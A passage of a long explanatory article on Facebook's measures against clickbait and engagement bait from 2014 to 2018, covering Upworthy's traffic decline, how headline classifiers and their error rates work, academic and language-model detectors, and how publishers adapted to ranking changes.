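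Later data from Gunosy, a Japanese news app, suggest that Galligan was right to be concerned. Homma, Seki and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest*, examined about 3.25 million clicks by 12,000 regular users in April 2020 and found that 28% of visits lasted five seconds or less. Visit length also depended heavily on what people liked to read. The median was about 27 seconds for people who mostly read about politics and 8 seconds for those who followed pop idols and models, many of whom may have opened an article just to see a photo. A 15-second threshold would classify most of the second group's visits as unsatisfying, even if they liked the photo. Facebook could reduce this error by comparing each visit with the same person's other visits, as it did in 2015 for time spent within the feed.

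Seki and Yoshida (2019), in *Analysis of User Dwell Time by Category in News Application*, examined news pages that readers left quickly. If the headline gives the result of a mayoral election, a reader already has nearly the whole story and may open the article, confirm the result and leave satisfied. One of the two researchers checked 321 popular pages with short visits and judged that the title and text failed to match on only 75 of them, under a quarter. This suggests that most of the pages people left quickly were not misleading clickbait. The evidence is weak, though, because it rests on one person's judgment and nobody asked the readers.

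The opposite error is also possible, because a headline that hides its subject can still lead to something people want to watch. Upworthy made this case with its "attention minutes". Nieman Lab's *You won't believe Upworthy's new way of measuring audience engagement* (2014) explains that the software checked every few seconds whether someone still seemed to be paying attention, based on signs such as a running video or a moving mouse. According to Digiday's *Scoreboard*, the health care video whose headline Pariser later rated two out of ten had received 14.2 million attention minutes. The video lasted eight minutes, so the total equals almost 1.8 million complete viewings. Upworthy didn't say how many other people had left immediately.

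People in Facebook's survey said they didn't want headlines like that one, yet it could have done well on time spent after the click. That measure indicates whether an article held its readers, while the survey had asked about headlines that help people choose what to read. When Facebook announced the August update, Upworthy's spokeswoman welcomed the company's interest in "engaged time".

### Upworthy loses most of its audience

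By then Upworthy had lost much of its audience. NPR's *Upworthy Was One Of The Hottest Sites Ever* (2017) printed the company's own figures. The measurement firm comScore published much lower ones, at least partly because it counted only visitors in the United States. The table gives both in millions of monthly visitors. The comScore figures come from Digiday's *Bumpy traffic* and, for April, from the Benton Institute's *Upworthy's Traffic Is Still Headed Down. Blame Us, Not Facebook, Says Upworthy* (2014).

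| Month | Upworthy's own count | comScore, US only |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | not given | 11.6 |
| November 2013 | 87 | 17.9 |
| December 2013 | 68 | 14.6 |
| January 2014 | 49 | 11.5 |
| February 2014 | not given | 12.3 |
| March 2014 | not given | 13.4 |
| April 2014 | not given | 10.7 |
| November 2014 | about 20 | not given |

Upworthy lost 67 million monthly visitors over the year, 38 million of them between November and January. Facebook's August 2014 update came later, so it can't have caused that part of the fall.

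Facebook's explanation was that its users didn't value the content. Its engineers said they could see people clicking on headlines like Upworthy's without staying long or sharing much, and a spokesperson stood by this account when NPR asked in 2017. Facebook may have used such signals before it announced that it did. But the change it announced in December 2013 concerned the quality of sources, and Upworthy's own data on attention conflict with Facebook's account.

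Koechley told Business Insider in early 2014 that a few enormous hits had inflated November's audience and that the company had expected a decline. He said Upworthy had also used its good fortune to "raise the bar", publishing fewer stories that were merely uplifting and unrelated to subjects such as inequality or discrimination. The American figures support his account of the spike, since January's audience was almost exactly as large as October's. HuffPost also attributed the decline to the November spike, which it traced to two posts that had spread unusually widely.

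If Facebook's ranking caused Upworthy's decline, similar sites should have lost traffic too, and some did. Elite Daily's traffic fell by 47% between November and January, according to Digiday's *Facebook withdrawal*, and a comScore executive doubted that the season could explain drops of 30% or more. But BuzzFeed grew from 22.6 million visitors to 26 million over the same two months. The sources also disagree about how much traffic changed. HuffPost reported that Distractify, a close imitator of Upworthy, grew in December, while Business Insider reported that it shrank. Digiday's two articles both use comScore data, but one implies that Upworthy lost 51% of its American audience and the other implies 36%.

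Stein, a former Upworthy employee, recalls in *No, Facebook does not just "show people what they want"* that a News Feed change cut the site's traffic in half overnight on Thursday, December 19, 2013, although readers were staying on the site and sharing its stories. The monthly figures are consistent with this. If traffic had stayed at November's level until December 18 and then halved, Upworthy would have had roughly 69 million visitors in December and 44 million in January. It reported 68 and 49 million. But a spike that faded gradually could produce similar totals, and the calculation is imprecise because people who visit on several days count only once in a monthly total. Stein's account also conflicts with Upworthy's statement at the time that it saw no evidence of a change in referrals from Facebook, though the company got most of its readers from Facebook and so had a reason to avoid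 a dispute with it.

In the spring of 2014 Pariser said that Upworthy's continuing decline was its own fault and also a choice. In 2017 he told NPR that a large part of the reason was that Facebook wanted to promote its own content instead of other people's. The Awl's *Platform Patched* makes a similar argument in more detail. Upworthy had done well by embedding long YouTube videos under headlines that people clicked, which gave Facebook strong signals of clicking, sharing and time spent. Then publishers began to upload videos directly to Facebook, where they played automatically in the feed, and a link to a video on another site looked clumsy by comparison. Facebook's video took off with the Ice Bucket Challenge in the summer of 2014, which was too late to explain the losses of the first winter, but it could explain much of the fall from 49 million to 20 million.

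It's harder to say what the August update did to Upworthy. The company gave NPR no figures for the months between January and November 2014, and comScore's numbers don't fill the gap. Digiday's *Upworthy goes clickbait-free* reports nearly 29 million visitors in the summer of 2014 and 13.3 million in May 2015, but the summer figure is almost three times the one for April 2014. Either Upworthy's audience recovered sharply and nobody reported it, or comScore had changed what it counted.

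Upworthy's audience probably fell because November had been exceptional, the site lost reach after the December change, and Facebook's own video later competed with it. This is the best-known case of a clickbait publisher losing its audience on Facebook, but it is poor evidence that measuring time after the click works.

In August 2016, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) wrote in Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* that the update demoting links people quickly came back from had "helped". But two years after that update, Pages were still relying on clickbait headlines and users were still asking for clear ones. Facebook decided to look at the wording of headlines, with a system that learned which phrases were typical of clickbait.

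## 2016–2017: Facebook trains classifiers to recognise clickbait headlines

In August 2016, Facebook announced a headline classifier, a program trained on labelled headlines to classify new ones as clickbait or not. Unlike the signals based on reading time, it could assess a post before anyone clicked on it. Ingram (2016), in *You'll Never Guess What Facebook Is Doing to Reduce Clickbait*, counted it as the company's fourth or fifth change aimed at clickbait in two years.

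According to Peysakhovich and Hendrix, Facebook first categorised tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait using two criteria, withholding information and exaggeration. "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…" met the first because it doesn't name the person. "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" met the second because apples are bad only for someone who eats too many every day. Members of a team at the company reviewed thousands of headlines against these criteria and checked one another's work.

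The program then looked for phrases that were common in the clickbait headlines but not in others, much as an email spam filter does. It identified clickbait posts and the Pages and web domains they came from. If a Page or domain consistently posted clickbait, its links appeared lower in News Feed until it stopped. Facebook didn't say how much clickbait counted as consistent.

### How a phrase filter works

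Facebook did not publish the algorithm, but a simple spam filter illustrates the principle. Suppose reviewers have labelled 10,000 clickbait headlines and 10,000 others. The phrase "what happens next" appears in 300 of the clickbait headlines (3%) and 6 of the others (0.06%), so it is 50 times more common in clickbait.

A new headline with the phrase may still not be clickbait, because most posts aren't. If 5% of the posts in a feed are clickbait, there is one clickbait post for every 19 others. The phrase multiplies those odds by 50:

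1/19 × 50 ≈ 2.6

Headlines that contain the phrase are therefore about 2.6 times as likely to be clickbait as not, a probability of about 72%.

If a headline contains several known phrases, the filter multiplies their ratios. In the table, "you won't believe" is 4 times more likely to appear in clickbait than in ordinary news, and "found guilty of" is 10 times more likely to appear in ordinary news.

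| Known phrases in the headline | Combined ratio | Probability of clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% |
| "what happens next" | 50 | 72% |
| "what happens next" and "you won't believe" | 200 | 91% |
| "what happens next" and "found guilty of" | 5 | 21% |

This method is called naive Bayes. It is naive because it treats each phrase as separate evidence. Writers who use one stock phrase often use another, so the filter can become too confident. It also needs many labelled headlines, because small counts make the ratios unreliable. The phrase appeared only 6 times in the ordinary headlines, and another sample of 10,000 might well contain it 3 or 10 times, which would change its ratio to 100 or 30.

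### How often the filter is right

Suppose the finished filter catches 80% of clickbait posts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. This is what it does with 10,000 posts if 5% of them are clickbait:

| | Clickbait | Other posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 190 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,310 | 9,410 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 posts the filter flags, 400, or about 68%, are clickbait. The filter wrongly flags only 2% of honest posts, but honest posts outnumber clickbait by 19 to 1, so they make up nearly a third of the posts it demotes. If half of all posts were clickbait, 98% of the posts the same filter flagged would be clickbait.

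Researchers call the 68% the filter's precision and the 80% its recall. They often combine the two into an F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high. This filter's F1 score is 0.73.

Facebook could demote fewer honest posts by requiring stronger evidence of clickbait. A stricter filter that caught 60% of clickbait and wrongly flagged 0.5% of other posts would miss 200 clickbait posts instead of 100, but 86% of the posts it flagged would be clickbait. Facebook's announcements gave no error rates, so publishers couldn't tell which kind of mistake the company preferred to make.

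### May 2017: single posts and separate signals

Nine months later, Babu, Liu and Zhang (2017) announced in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* that Facebook would also demote individual posts. A post with a clickbait headline could now lose reach even if its publisher rarely used such headlines.

Facebook also began to detect withholding and exaggeration separately, because it had learned from the 2016 system that this worked better. For the new version, it labelled hundreds of thousands of headlines for each form separately. Facebook didn't explain in its announcement why separate signals were more accurate, but its examples suggest a reason. "When She Looked Under Her Couch Cushions And Saw THIS…" uses "she" and "this", which refer to nothing the reader knows. "WOW! Ginger tea is the secret to everlasting youth" names its subject but makes an extravagant claim. The two headlines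 have almost no words in common, so a program may learn the two patterns more easily if they are kept separate.

The third change was to test the system in other languages, since a list of English phrases is little help in finding clickbait in Turkish. Facebook added eight languages in July 2018, including Turkish, Russian and Hindi, and then Indonesian and Bengali that December.

### Penalties on publishers and on posts

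Digiday reported that Facebook had aimed the 2016 penalty at content farms and other disreputable publishers, and that judging individual posts let Facebook penalise "premium" publishers too. To see how the two penalties differ, suppose the filter from the earlier example is applied to four Pages that each post 100 links.

| Page | Clickbait posts | Posts the filter flags, on average |
|---|---|---|
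| Careful newspaper | 0 | 2 |
| Newspaper that sometimes uses clickbait | 5 | 6 |
| Mixed site | 50 | 41 |
| Content farm | 100 | 80 |

If Facebook demotes every Page with more than 30 flags, it will demote the content farm and almost certainly not the careful newspaper. A penalty on publishers can therefore work well even with an inaccurate filter, as long as the filter's mistakes are spread evenly among publishers. But the filter might mistake a magazine's usual style for clickbait, and most of its mistakes would then fall on that magazine.

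The penalty on publishers also demotes the 50 honest posts from the mixed site and does not demote the five clickbait posts from the second newspaper. A penalty on posts would demote about four of those five, along with about two honest posts from each newspaper.

*Stop Clickbait* (Chakraborty, Paranjape and colleagues, 2016) gives some idea of how many non-clickbait posts a penalty on whole domains might hit. The researchers collected 8,069 articles from BuzzFeed, Upworthy and three similar sites, and volunteers judged the headlines. A majority judged 446 of the headlines, about 6%, not to be clickbait. Many articles in BuzzFeed's news section, for example, had traditional headlines.

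The two penalties also give publishers different incentives. With a threshold of 30 flags, the second newspaper could post several more clickbait headlines without penalty, whereas the mixed site could recover the reach of all its posts by using fewer. With a penalty on individual posts, only the post with the clickbait headline can lose reach, so a publisher can try many such headlines and benefit from those the filter misses. Facebook kept both penalties. Fortune's *Facebook Is Changing Its News Feed Algorithm Again* (2017) reports that in June 2017 it added another, against people who often shared links to clickbait.

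### The first public detectors

Facebook kept its labelled headlines private, but academic researchers building detectors at the same time published their data and scores. *Clickbait Detection* (Potthast, Köpsel and colleagues, 2016) presented the first public collection, 2,992 tweets from the 20 news publishers with the most retweets in 2014. Three people judged each tweet, and the majority considered 767 of them (26%) clickbait, according to Webis, the research group that distributes the data. The detector used 215 features of each tweet and had a precision and recall of 0.76.

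Chakraborty and colleagues had a larger dataset and better scores. They took 7,500 clickbait headlines from the five sites and 7,500 ordinary ones from Wikinews, where volunteers write the news under a strict style guide. The clickbait headlines averaged 10 words and the Wikinews headlines 7, because clickbait used full sentences while traditional headlines leave out small words. About 22% of the clickbait headlines contained a contraction such as "you'll", compared with 0.6% of the Wikinews headlines.

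A classifier that combined 14 features of this kind was 93% accurate. Downworthy, a browser add-on with a fixed list of clickbait phrases, was 76% accurate on the same headlines. Chakraborty's team pointed out that somebody has to keep updating such a list as new phrases appear.

The classifier would probably do worse in a feed than its 93% accuracy suggests. All the ordinary headlines came from Wikinews, so it may have learned partly to recognise Wikinews's style. Clickbait also made up half of the headlines. On that mix, the classifier's precision of 0.95 and recall of 0.90 imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of ordinary headlines. At those error rates, only half of its flags would be right in a feed where 5% of posts are clickbait.

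The team also released the classifier as a browser extension, which 37 people used in April 2016. The classifier was 94% accurate across the sites they visited, including Facebook. But this figure depends on users noticing and reporting mistakes, and they might not have reported a misleading headline that looked honest.

### The Clickbait Challenge of 2017

A public competition soon provided a harder test. *Crowdsourcing a Large Corpus of Clickbait on Twitter* (Potthast, Gollub and colleagues, 2018) presents a new collection of 38,517 tweets from 27 large news publishers, including The New York Times, BuzzFeed and Breitbart. Clickbait and ordinary headlines now came from the same publishers, so a program couldn't succeed just by recognising a site's style.

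Five paid online workers rated how heavily each tweet used clickbait techniques, on a four-point scale from "not" to "heavily". Potthast and Hagen (2018) explain in *The Clickbait Challenge 2017* that the organisers chose a scale because every message with a link tries to attract clicks to some extent. The workers often disagreed, scoring 0.21 on a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.36 when the organisers reduced the four grades to two.

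The organisers gave contestants about half of the tweets for training and withheld the rest for testing. Of 100 teams that registered, 13 submitted a working detector. The winner, by Yiwei Zhou, had a precision of 0.72, a recall of 0.65 and an F1 score of 0.68. Several researchers had reported much higher scores, above 0.9, on earlier datasets. If the winner's error rates stayed the same in a feed with 5% clickbait, only about 30% of the posts it flagged would be clickbait.

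Accuracy can also be misleading, as the competition showed. One entry found just 1.2% of the clickbait but was still 76% accurate, because about three quarters of the tweets weren't clickbait and it labelled nearly all of those correctly. Zhou's winning detector was 86% accurate.

Zhou's program used only the text of the tweet. Several other entries also used the linked article, and none of them did better. But the workers had rated the tweet's use of clickbait techniques, not whether the article delivered what the tweet promised, so using the article could do little to improve a program's results.

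### Detectors based on language models

Researchers now build most detectors from language models. Some take a fairly small model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, and train it further on labelled headlines. Others give a chatbot's model a definition of clickbait, sometimes with examples, and ask it to judge each headline. Four comparisons from 2025 and 2026 found that the specially trained detectors did better.

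*An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (Nofar, Portal and colleagues, 2025) used clickbait that GPT-4o produced by rewriting real news headlines. *What Makes You CLIC* (Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues, 2025) used 2,907 headlines collected from Croatian news sites, each judged by five people. *Acting Flatterers via LLMs Sycophancy* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used three existing datasets. To build their detector, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write arguments on both sides about each headline, then trained a smaller model on the headlines and arguments. *Click it or Leave it* (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, 2026) combined three public collections, including the tweets from the 2017 challenge.

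| Test | Measure | Best trained detector | Best result from prompting a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines rewritten by GPT-4o | F1 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Croatian headlines | F1 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Zhang's first dataset | Accuracy | 94% | 89% |
| Zhang's second dataset | Accuracy | 88% | 86% |
| Zhang's third dataset | Accuracy | 74% | 66% |
| Pooled public collections | F1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The largest gap, in the first row, is the least informative. The detector was trained on headlines that GPT-4o had rewritten in the same way as those in the test, so it could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing habits, which don't always match the label. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dataset made with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. When asked to apply the curiosity gap to a headline about a White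 House official who expected a delay in reaching the debt limit, GPT-4o-mini wrote "The White House budget chief reveals shocking delay in debt limit", which exaggerates the news but withholds nothing.

The prompted models' scores on the Croatian headlines are worse than they look. About half the headlines were clickbait, so a program that flagged every one would have an F1 score of about 0.7. GPT-4.1's best score was 0.68, and Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, reached the 0.73 in the table.

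Simple methods also remain competitive. On the pooled collections, a program that used only word frequencies scored an F1 of 0.83, almost the same as that of Gemini 3 Flash with examples. The winning detector combined a language model's representation of each headline with 15 simple measures, such as how often it used superlatives or the word "you". The measures raised its score from 0.86 to 0.91.

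These researchers prompted models that were older or smaller than the best ones available in late 2026, so the scores don't show the limit of what prompting can do. But even a better model can't entirely solve the problem of people meaning different things by clickbait. A detector trained on a dataset can learn where its labellers drew the line, while a prompted model has only a definition and a few examples. Still, disagreement among people may not explain most of the errors. Anđelić's team found that the headlines that were difficult for their trained model were not especially the ones that had divided the human judges.

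### What a headline can't reveal

Anđelić's team also examined the headlines that prompted models kept getting wrong. The false alarms were mostly factual headlines with dramatic features, such as one reporting that five American soldiers had been killed in Iraq within 24 hours. The missed clickbait was calm in tone but left out something essential. One such headline reads, in translation, "He didn't need an editor. He knew everything about writing", without identifying the man. The vague library headline, "The Council Just Voted on Something You Use Every Week", could likewise get past a phrase filter because it contains no stock phrase.

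Exaggeration is even harder to detect. The invented headline "Scientists Prove Coffee Prevents Dementia" would be accurate if the article described several large trials that supported it, but a program that reads only headlines has to give it the same score whether or not the article does. The program can learn that "prove" and "prevents" often appear in exaggerated headlines, but then it will also penalise a site that has the evidence. Anđelić's team warned that a deployed detector could suppress real journalism in this way.

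A detector could also read the article, but this takes more computing. *Clickbait detection* (2026) argues that many detectors are hard to deploy because they need the full article or a model that takes a lot of computing. Simple comparisons between headline and article aren't enough. One of Michaluk's measures is how similar their words are, but an article about coffee and dementia would match the headline closely even if it contradicted the word "prove".

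Another approach is to let readers judge for themselves. *ClickGuard* (Michaluk, Kubita and Urban, 2026) describes a browser extension that estimates the probability of clickbait and summarises the article in a sentence or two. The summary can supply what the headline withheld, and it is useful even to readers who define clickbait differently from the detector.

People disagree about which headlines they want to avoid. Chakraborty's team showed 200 clickbait headlines to 12 regular news readers and asked which ones they would block. On average, two readers agreed on only 15% of the headlines that at least one of them wanted to block. The team therefore had its extension learn each person's preferences. Facebook's announcements described one definition for everyone, and Bilton (2017), writing for Nieman Lab, expected the 2017 update to worry publishers whose idea of clickbait differed from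 Facebook's.

### Rewording a headline to pass

Publishers can also change their wording once a filter recognises it. When Facebook announced the first classifier, Will Oremus of Slate told Science Friday in *People Don’t Like Clickbait. You’ll Never Believe Facebook’s Reaction* (2016) that he expected people to find different kinds of headlines to lure readers to the same poor articles.

Rewording a headline is very effective against a simple phrase filter. If an editor replaces "what happens next" with "how it ended", and the new phrase isn't on the list, the estimated probability of clickbait falls from 72% to 5%, even though the headline withholds just as much. Facebook could label new headlines and add the phrase later, but the publisher would benefit in the meantime. Adding words typical of ordinary news also lowers the score. Nofar's team describes "disguised" clickbait, in which publishers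 insert innocuous text or images to mislead a detector.

Detectors that use language models are less sensitive to small changes in a headline. In *ClickGuard* (unrelated to the browser extension of the same name), Chawla, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) altered headlines by swapping in synonyms, adding typing errors, and deleting or shuffling words. The output of detectors that relied only on surface features, such as punctuation and parts of speech, shifted by 0.42 to 0.48 on average. The output of the combined detector, which also used BERT, shifted by less than 0.08. This is evidence that the combined detector doesn't depend on a few exact words. But these alterations weren't chosen to fool it, and a publisher would look for ones that do.

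Language models can make that search easier. Aperstein's team built a system to help editors rewrite dull headlines so that they attract more readers without becoming clickbait. As the model writes, one program estimates how likely the unfinished headline is to become clickbait and another how engaging it will be, and the system favours words that keep the first estimate low and the second high. But because it relies on a clickbait score, it could also produce headlines that mislead readers in ways the scoring program hasn't learned to recognise. Publishers in 2017 could do something similar by hand, posting headlines with different wording and keeping the kinds that Facebook didn't demote.

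## 2014–2018: how publishers adapted

Some publishers invested in original stories, some moved to video because Facebook favoured it, and some asked readers directly for likes, tags and comments. In December 2017 Facebook began demoting posts that made such requests. A month later it announced it would favour posts that started conversations, and some publishers found that the posts people argued about did best.

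### Fewer curiosity gaps

Upworthy gave up curiosity-gap headlines after imitators such as ViralNova flooded Facebook with them, according to Amy O'Leary, who became its editorial director in early 2015. *Upworthy pivoted, and you’ll never guess what happened next* (Ingram, 2015) reports her account and Koechley's apology at a conference: "We sort of unleashed a monster."

Other publishers had reason to cut back on clickbait without giving it up. The Media Management and Transformation Centre (2021), a Swedish research centre, summarises a study of how much clickbait news outlets posted. On Facebook, interactions such as clicks, likes and shares peaked when about 21% of an outlet's posts were clickbait, and posting more than that annoyed readers. On Twitter, interactions peaked at only 6%. Outlets kept experimenting with how much clickbait they posted and copied one another.

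A publisher at the 21% peak could also have avoided a penalty on its whole Page, because the hypothetical filter in the previous section would flag about 18 of its 100 posts, well below the threshold of 30.

### Original stories, tested headlines

When Upworthy's traffic fell in the winter of 2013–14, its staff tried resizing thumbnails and drawing arrows on pictures. Then one of its data staff noticed that Facebook seemed to be looking for text inside a post, according to a Gizmodo history of the site based partly on interviews with former employees. An editor recalled that within 24 hours everyone was writing long articles. After that, Upworthy hired a copy chief to check its facts and announced a partnership with ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom.

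Upworthy made a bigger change in 2015, when it began to focus on original stories. O'Leary joined from The New York Times, and Upworthy laid off six people, hired about five new writers and retired the job title "curator". Pariser explained in Gutelle's *Upworthy Is Making More Original Content* that no one else was telling some important stories. O'Leary told Ingram that "you can go crazy trying to game an algorithm" and that the aim was to build good content.

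Upworthy still used audience data to decide what to make and still tested its headlines. According to Gizmodo, writers were trying out headlines and thumbnails on Facebook for "clickiness" until a few weeks before mass layoffs in 2018, and a test could take more than an hour. So an article could be much better researched than the videos of 2013 and still go out under whichever headline drew the most clicks.

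Older publishers adjusted their reporting too. McClatchy, a chain of 31 daily newspapers, made Facebook traffic central to its strategy. Its vice president of news, Tim Grieve, told the Reno News & Review that Facebook had forced publishers to make sure they were "writing stories that connect with people".

### The move to video

In early 2016, less than a year after it turned to original stories, Upworthy laid off 14 people and moved its resources into video. "Facebook's telling us to do video, so we do video," an editor told Gizmodo. Upworthy made several series, licensed others and signed a deal to supply video to Facebook Live. MTV News, Mic, Vocativ, Mashable and Vice Media made similar changes over the next year.

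Upworthy said its videos were soon getting 256 million views a month, while its website had fewer than 10 million visitors. The videos did well by the measure Facebook favoured, but the advertising deals didn't cover Upworthy's spending. Good bought the company in 2017, and 31 of its editorial staff lost their jobs the following year. Upworthy's managers blamed Good for the layoffs, but a former Good employee said Upworthy had already run out of money.

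Publishers could also easily satisfy Facebook's preference for video without making anything worth watching. Some produced documentaries, but Gizmodo compares much of the output to PowerPoint slides. The fact-checking site Snopes (2017) noticed that publishers often posted "videos" in which the picture hardly moved, because Facebook gave videos more weight than photos.

### Asking for likes and comments

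Engagement bait is a post that asks for likes, shares, tags or comments to gain reach. Snopes describes five types that Facebook illustrated when it announced it would demote such posts. The examples in this table are invented.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Vote bait | "Press Love to keep the library open or Angry to close it" |
| React bait | "LIKE this if you have a library card" |
| Share bait | "Share this post for a chance to win a book token" |
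| Tag bait | "Tag a friend who never returns their books" |
| Comment bait | "Comment YES if you love reading" |

Snopes said that fake news publishers often used the tactic, for instance by inventing political opinions for celebrities. Neither Snopes nor Facebook named particular publishers.

Engagement bait works because feeds score posts on predicted likes, comments and shares as well as clicks. Suppose 2% of the people who see a photo of a library would click "like", and a caption asking for likes raises this to 6%. The photo is no more interesting, but the part of its score that comes from likes triples. The caption takes seconds to write, and the post doesn't need a link or an article.

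Asking for likes could also help a disappointing article get past one of Facebook's defences against clickbait. In 2014 Facebook began treating many clicks with few likes as a sign that readers felt let down, and asking for likes raises the number of likes per click. Facebook could detect some of these requested likes by separating likes made before a click from those made afterwards, since many people would like the post without opening the article.

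### The demotion of December 2017

On December 18, 2017, Facebook announced that it would demote individual posts that used engagement bait. Silverman and Huang wrote in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* that teams at the company had reviewed and categorised hundreds of thousands of posts to train a model to detect the different types. As it had with clickbait, Facebook added a stricter penalty for Pages that used the tactic repeatedly, which it phased in over several weeks to give publishers time to adapt.

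Many honest posts also ask people to do something, so Facebook exempted requests for help, advice or recommendations, such as circulating a report of a missing child, raising money for a cause or asking for travel tips. Meta's *Engagement Bait*, the company's current guideline, also exempts posts that ask people to show whether they support an issue. This protects ordinary campaigning, but publishers might also get around the rule by changing "LIKE this if you have a library card", which is engagement bait, to "LIKE this if you want to save the library".

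Facebook's demotion of engagement bait at first covered only posts in English. By June 2018 Facebook had extended it to 22 other languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Korean. In November 2018 it began to demote comments containing engagement bait, and in January 2019 videos with engagement bait in the audio. Without the last two changes, a publisher could have moved the request for engagement into a comment under the post or had a presenter say it aloud.

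Engagement bait survived the penalties, at least on other platforms. Engadget's *Meta is working to fix Threads' engagement bait problem* reports that posts that attract many replies often go viral on Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, and that Mosseri acknowledged an increase in engagement bait there in October 2024.

### Referrals to 136 news sites

*Algorithms and Online News*, by the economists Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker (2025), gives the best available estimate of how the December update affected publishers. The update demoted engagement bait, which the paper sometimes calls clickbait. Chiou and Tucker used data from comScore, which tracks the browsing of more than two million Americans, to count monthly visits from Facebook and from Twitter to 136 news sites.

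Twitter was the comparison because it hadn't changed its ranking at the time. News traffic rises and falls with events, so a drop in visits from Facebook wouldn't by itself show that Facebook's ranking change had an effect. If visits from Facebook fell to 80% of their earlier level while visits from Twitter fell to 93%, the relative change would be 0.80 / 0.93 = 0.86, a fall of 14%. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two sources of traffic would otherwise have moved in parallel.

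Chiou and Tucker estimated a fall of 14%. Their paper also gives the figure as 24%, an arithmetic slip in subtracting 0.86 from 1. The 14% estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 27% to a rise of about 1.5%, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

The average conceals a large difference between old and new sites. Chiou and Tucker divided the sites into four groups by the year of their founding, which ranged from 1786 to 2016. Their coefficients imply these changes in Facebook referrals relative to Twitter:

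| Age group | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Oldest quarter | +3% |
| Second quarter | +6% |
| Third quarter | −21% |
| Newest quarter | −37% |

Only the newest group differed significantly from the oldest. Chiou and Tucker suggest that newer sites relied more on engagement bait because they had fewer loyal readers. This is plausible, but Chiou and Tucker didn't examine what the sites posted. Newer sites may have lost traffic for another reason, such as a greater dependence on Facebook.

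Chiou and Tucker also measured sites' technical skill by their scores out of 100 for search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of designing pages to appear high in search results. Facebook referrals to sites with above-median scores fell in December and returned to their earlier level in January. Sites with lower scores showed no such recovery. Chiou and Tucker think the skilled sites either replaced engagement bait with something equally effective or found another way to game the ranking.

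Facebook announced the update on December 18, more than halfway through the month, and introduced the stricter Page penalty over the following weeks. A fall in December that disappeared in January could therefore be a quick adaptation or an ordinary monthly fluctuation. Chiou and Tucker show the recovery only in a graph and don't test whether the two groups differed significantly.

There is also little data from before the update. The paper gives its period as August 2017 to March 2018, but its data seems to include only two months before the change, October and November. Its 1,632 observations equal 136 sites times two platforms times six months, and its check for earlier trends calls those two months the whole period before the change. That check compared the two months and found no statistically significant trend, but its estimate was a relative fall of about 20% in Facebook referrals,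 larger than the 14% the paper attributes to the update. According to the paper, leaving out October didn't change the results, which is somewhat reassuring.

Chiou and Tucker also found that people logged off Facebook about 20% less often, relative to Twitter, after the update. They interpret this as a sign that the feed had improved. But the estimate is based on 12 numbers, one for each platform in each month, and a person can stay on a site longer without enjoying it more.

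### January 2018: points for conversation

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people, showing more posts from friends and family and therefore fewer from publishers. In the announcement, which Nieman Lab quoted, Mosseri warned Pages to expect less reach and fewer referrals. According to *Facebook Friends?* (Gruen and Townes, 2018), he also said that Pages would lose less if their posts prompted conversations between friends. Publishers therefore knew to pursue those conversations next.

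Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change would make time on the site more valuable, even if people spent less of it there. Internal documents leaked by a former employee, Frances Haugen, showed that Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and it feared people might eventually stop using the site (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, The Wall Street Journal).

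The documents give the points Facebook assigned to each interaction:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units of text. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's account of the documents for CNN, describes how a team chose the weights in just over a month. The team surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments that gave some people's posts slightly more likes or comments to predict how much more those people would post.

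The surveys covered interactions in general, so a friendly comment and an insult got the same weight. Suppose the newspaper posts its clear headline about the library closures and gets 60 likes, 5 reactions and 4 significant comments. It also posts "Should People Who Never Read Have to Pay for Libraries?" and gets 10 likes, 30 mostly angry reactions and 40 significant comments.

- Clear headline: 60 + (5 × 5) + (4 × 30) = 205 points
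- Provocative question: 10 + (30 × 5) + (40 × 30) = 1,360 points

Even if everyone arguing about the second post were a stranger, its total would fall only to 408, about twice that of the first. The question names its subject and makes no exaggerated claim, so it isn't clickbait in Facebook's sense. It also doesn't ask for comments, so neither of Facebook's filters would be likely to catch it.

### Posts that started arguments

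In the autumn of 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to a senior Facebook official about the posts that Facebook's ranking rewarded. His example was BuzzFeed's own "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about animals and self-care had trouble reaching an audience. Peretti said the ranking also rewarded junk science, disturbing news and gross images, and that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

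BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, since its traffic in the first half of 2018 was 13% lower than in the previous six months. But Facebook's data scientists took BuzzFeed's email seriously, and the company's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage and sensationalism. One Polish party estimated that the change to the news feed had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain told the researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks but that "you use what works".

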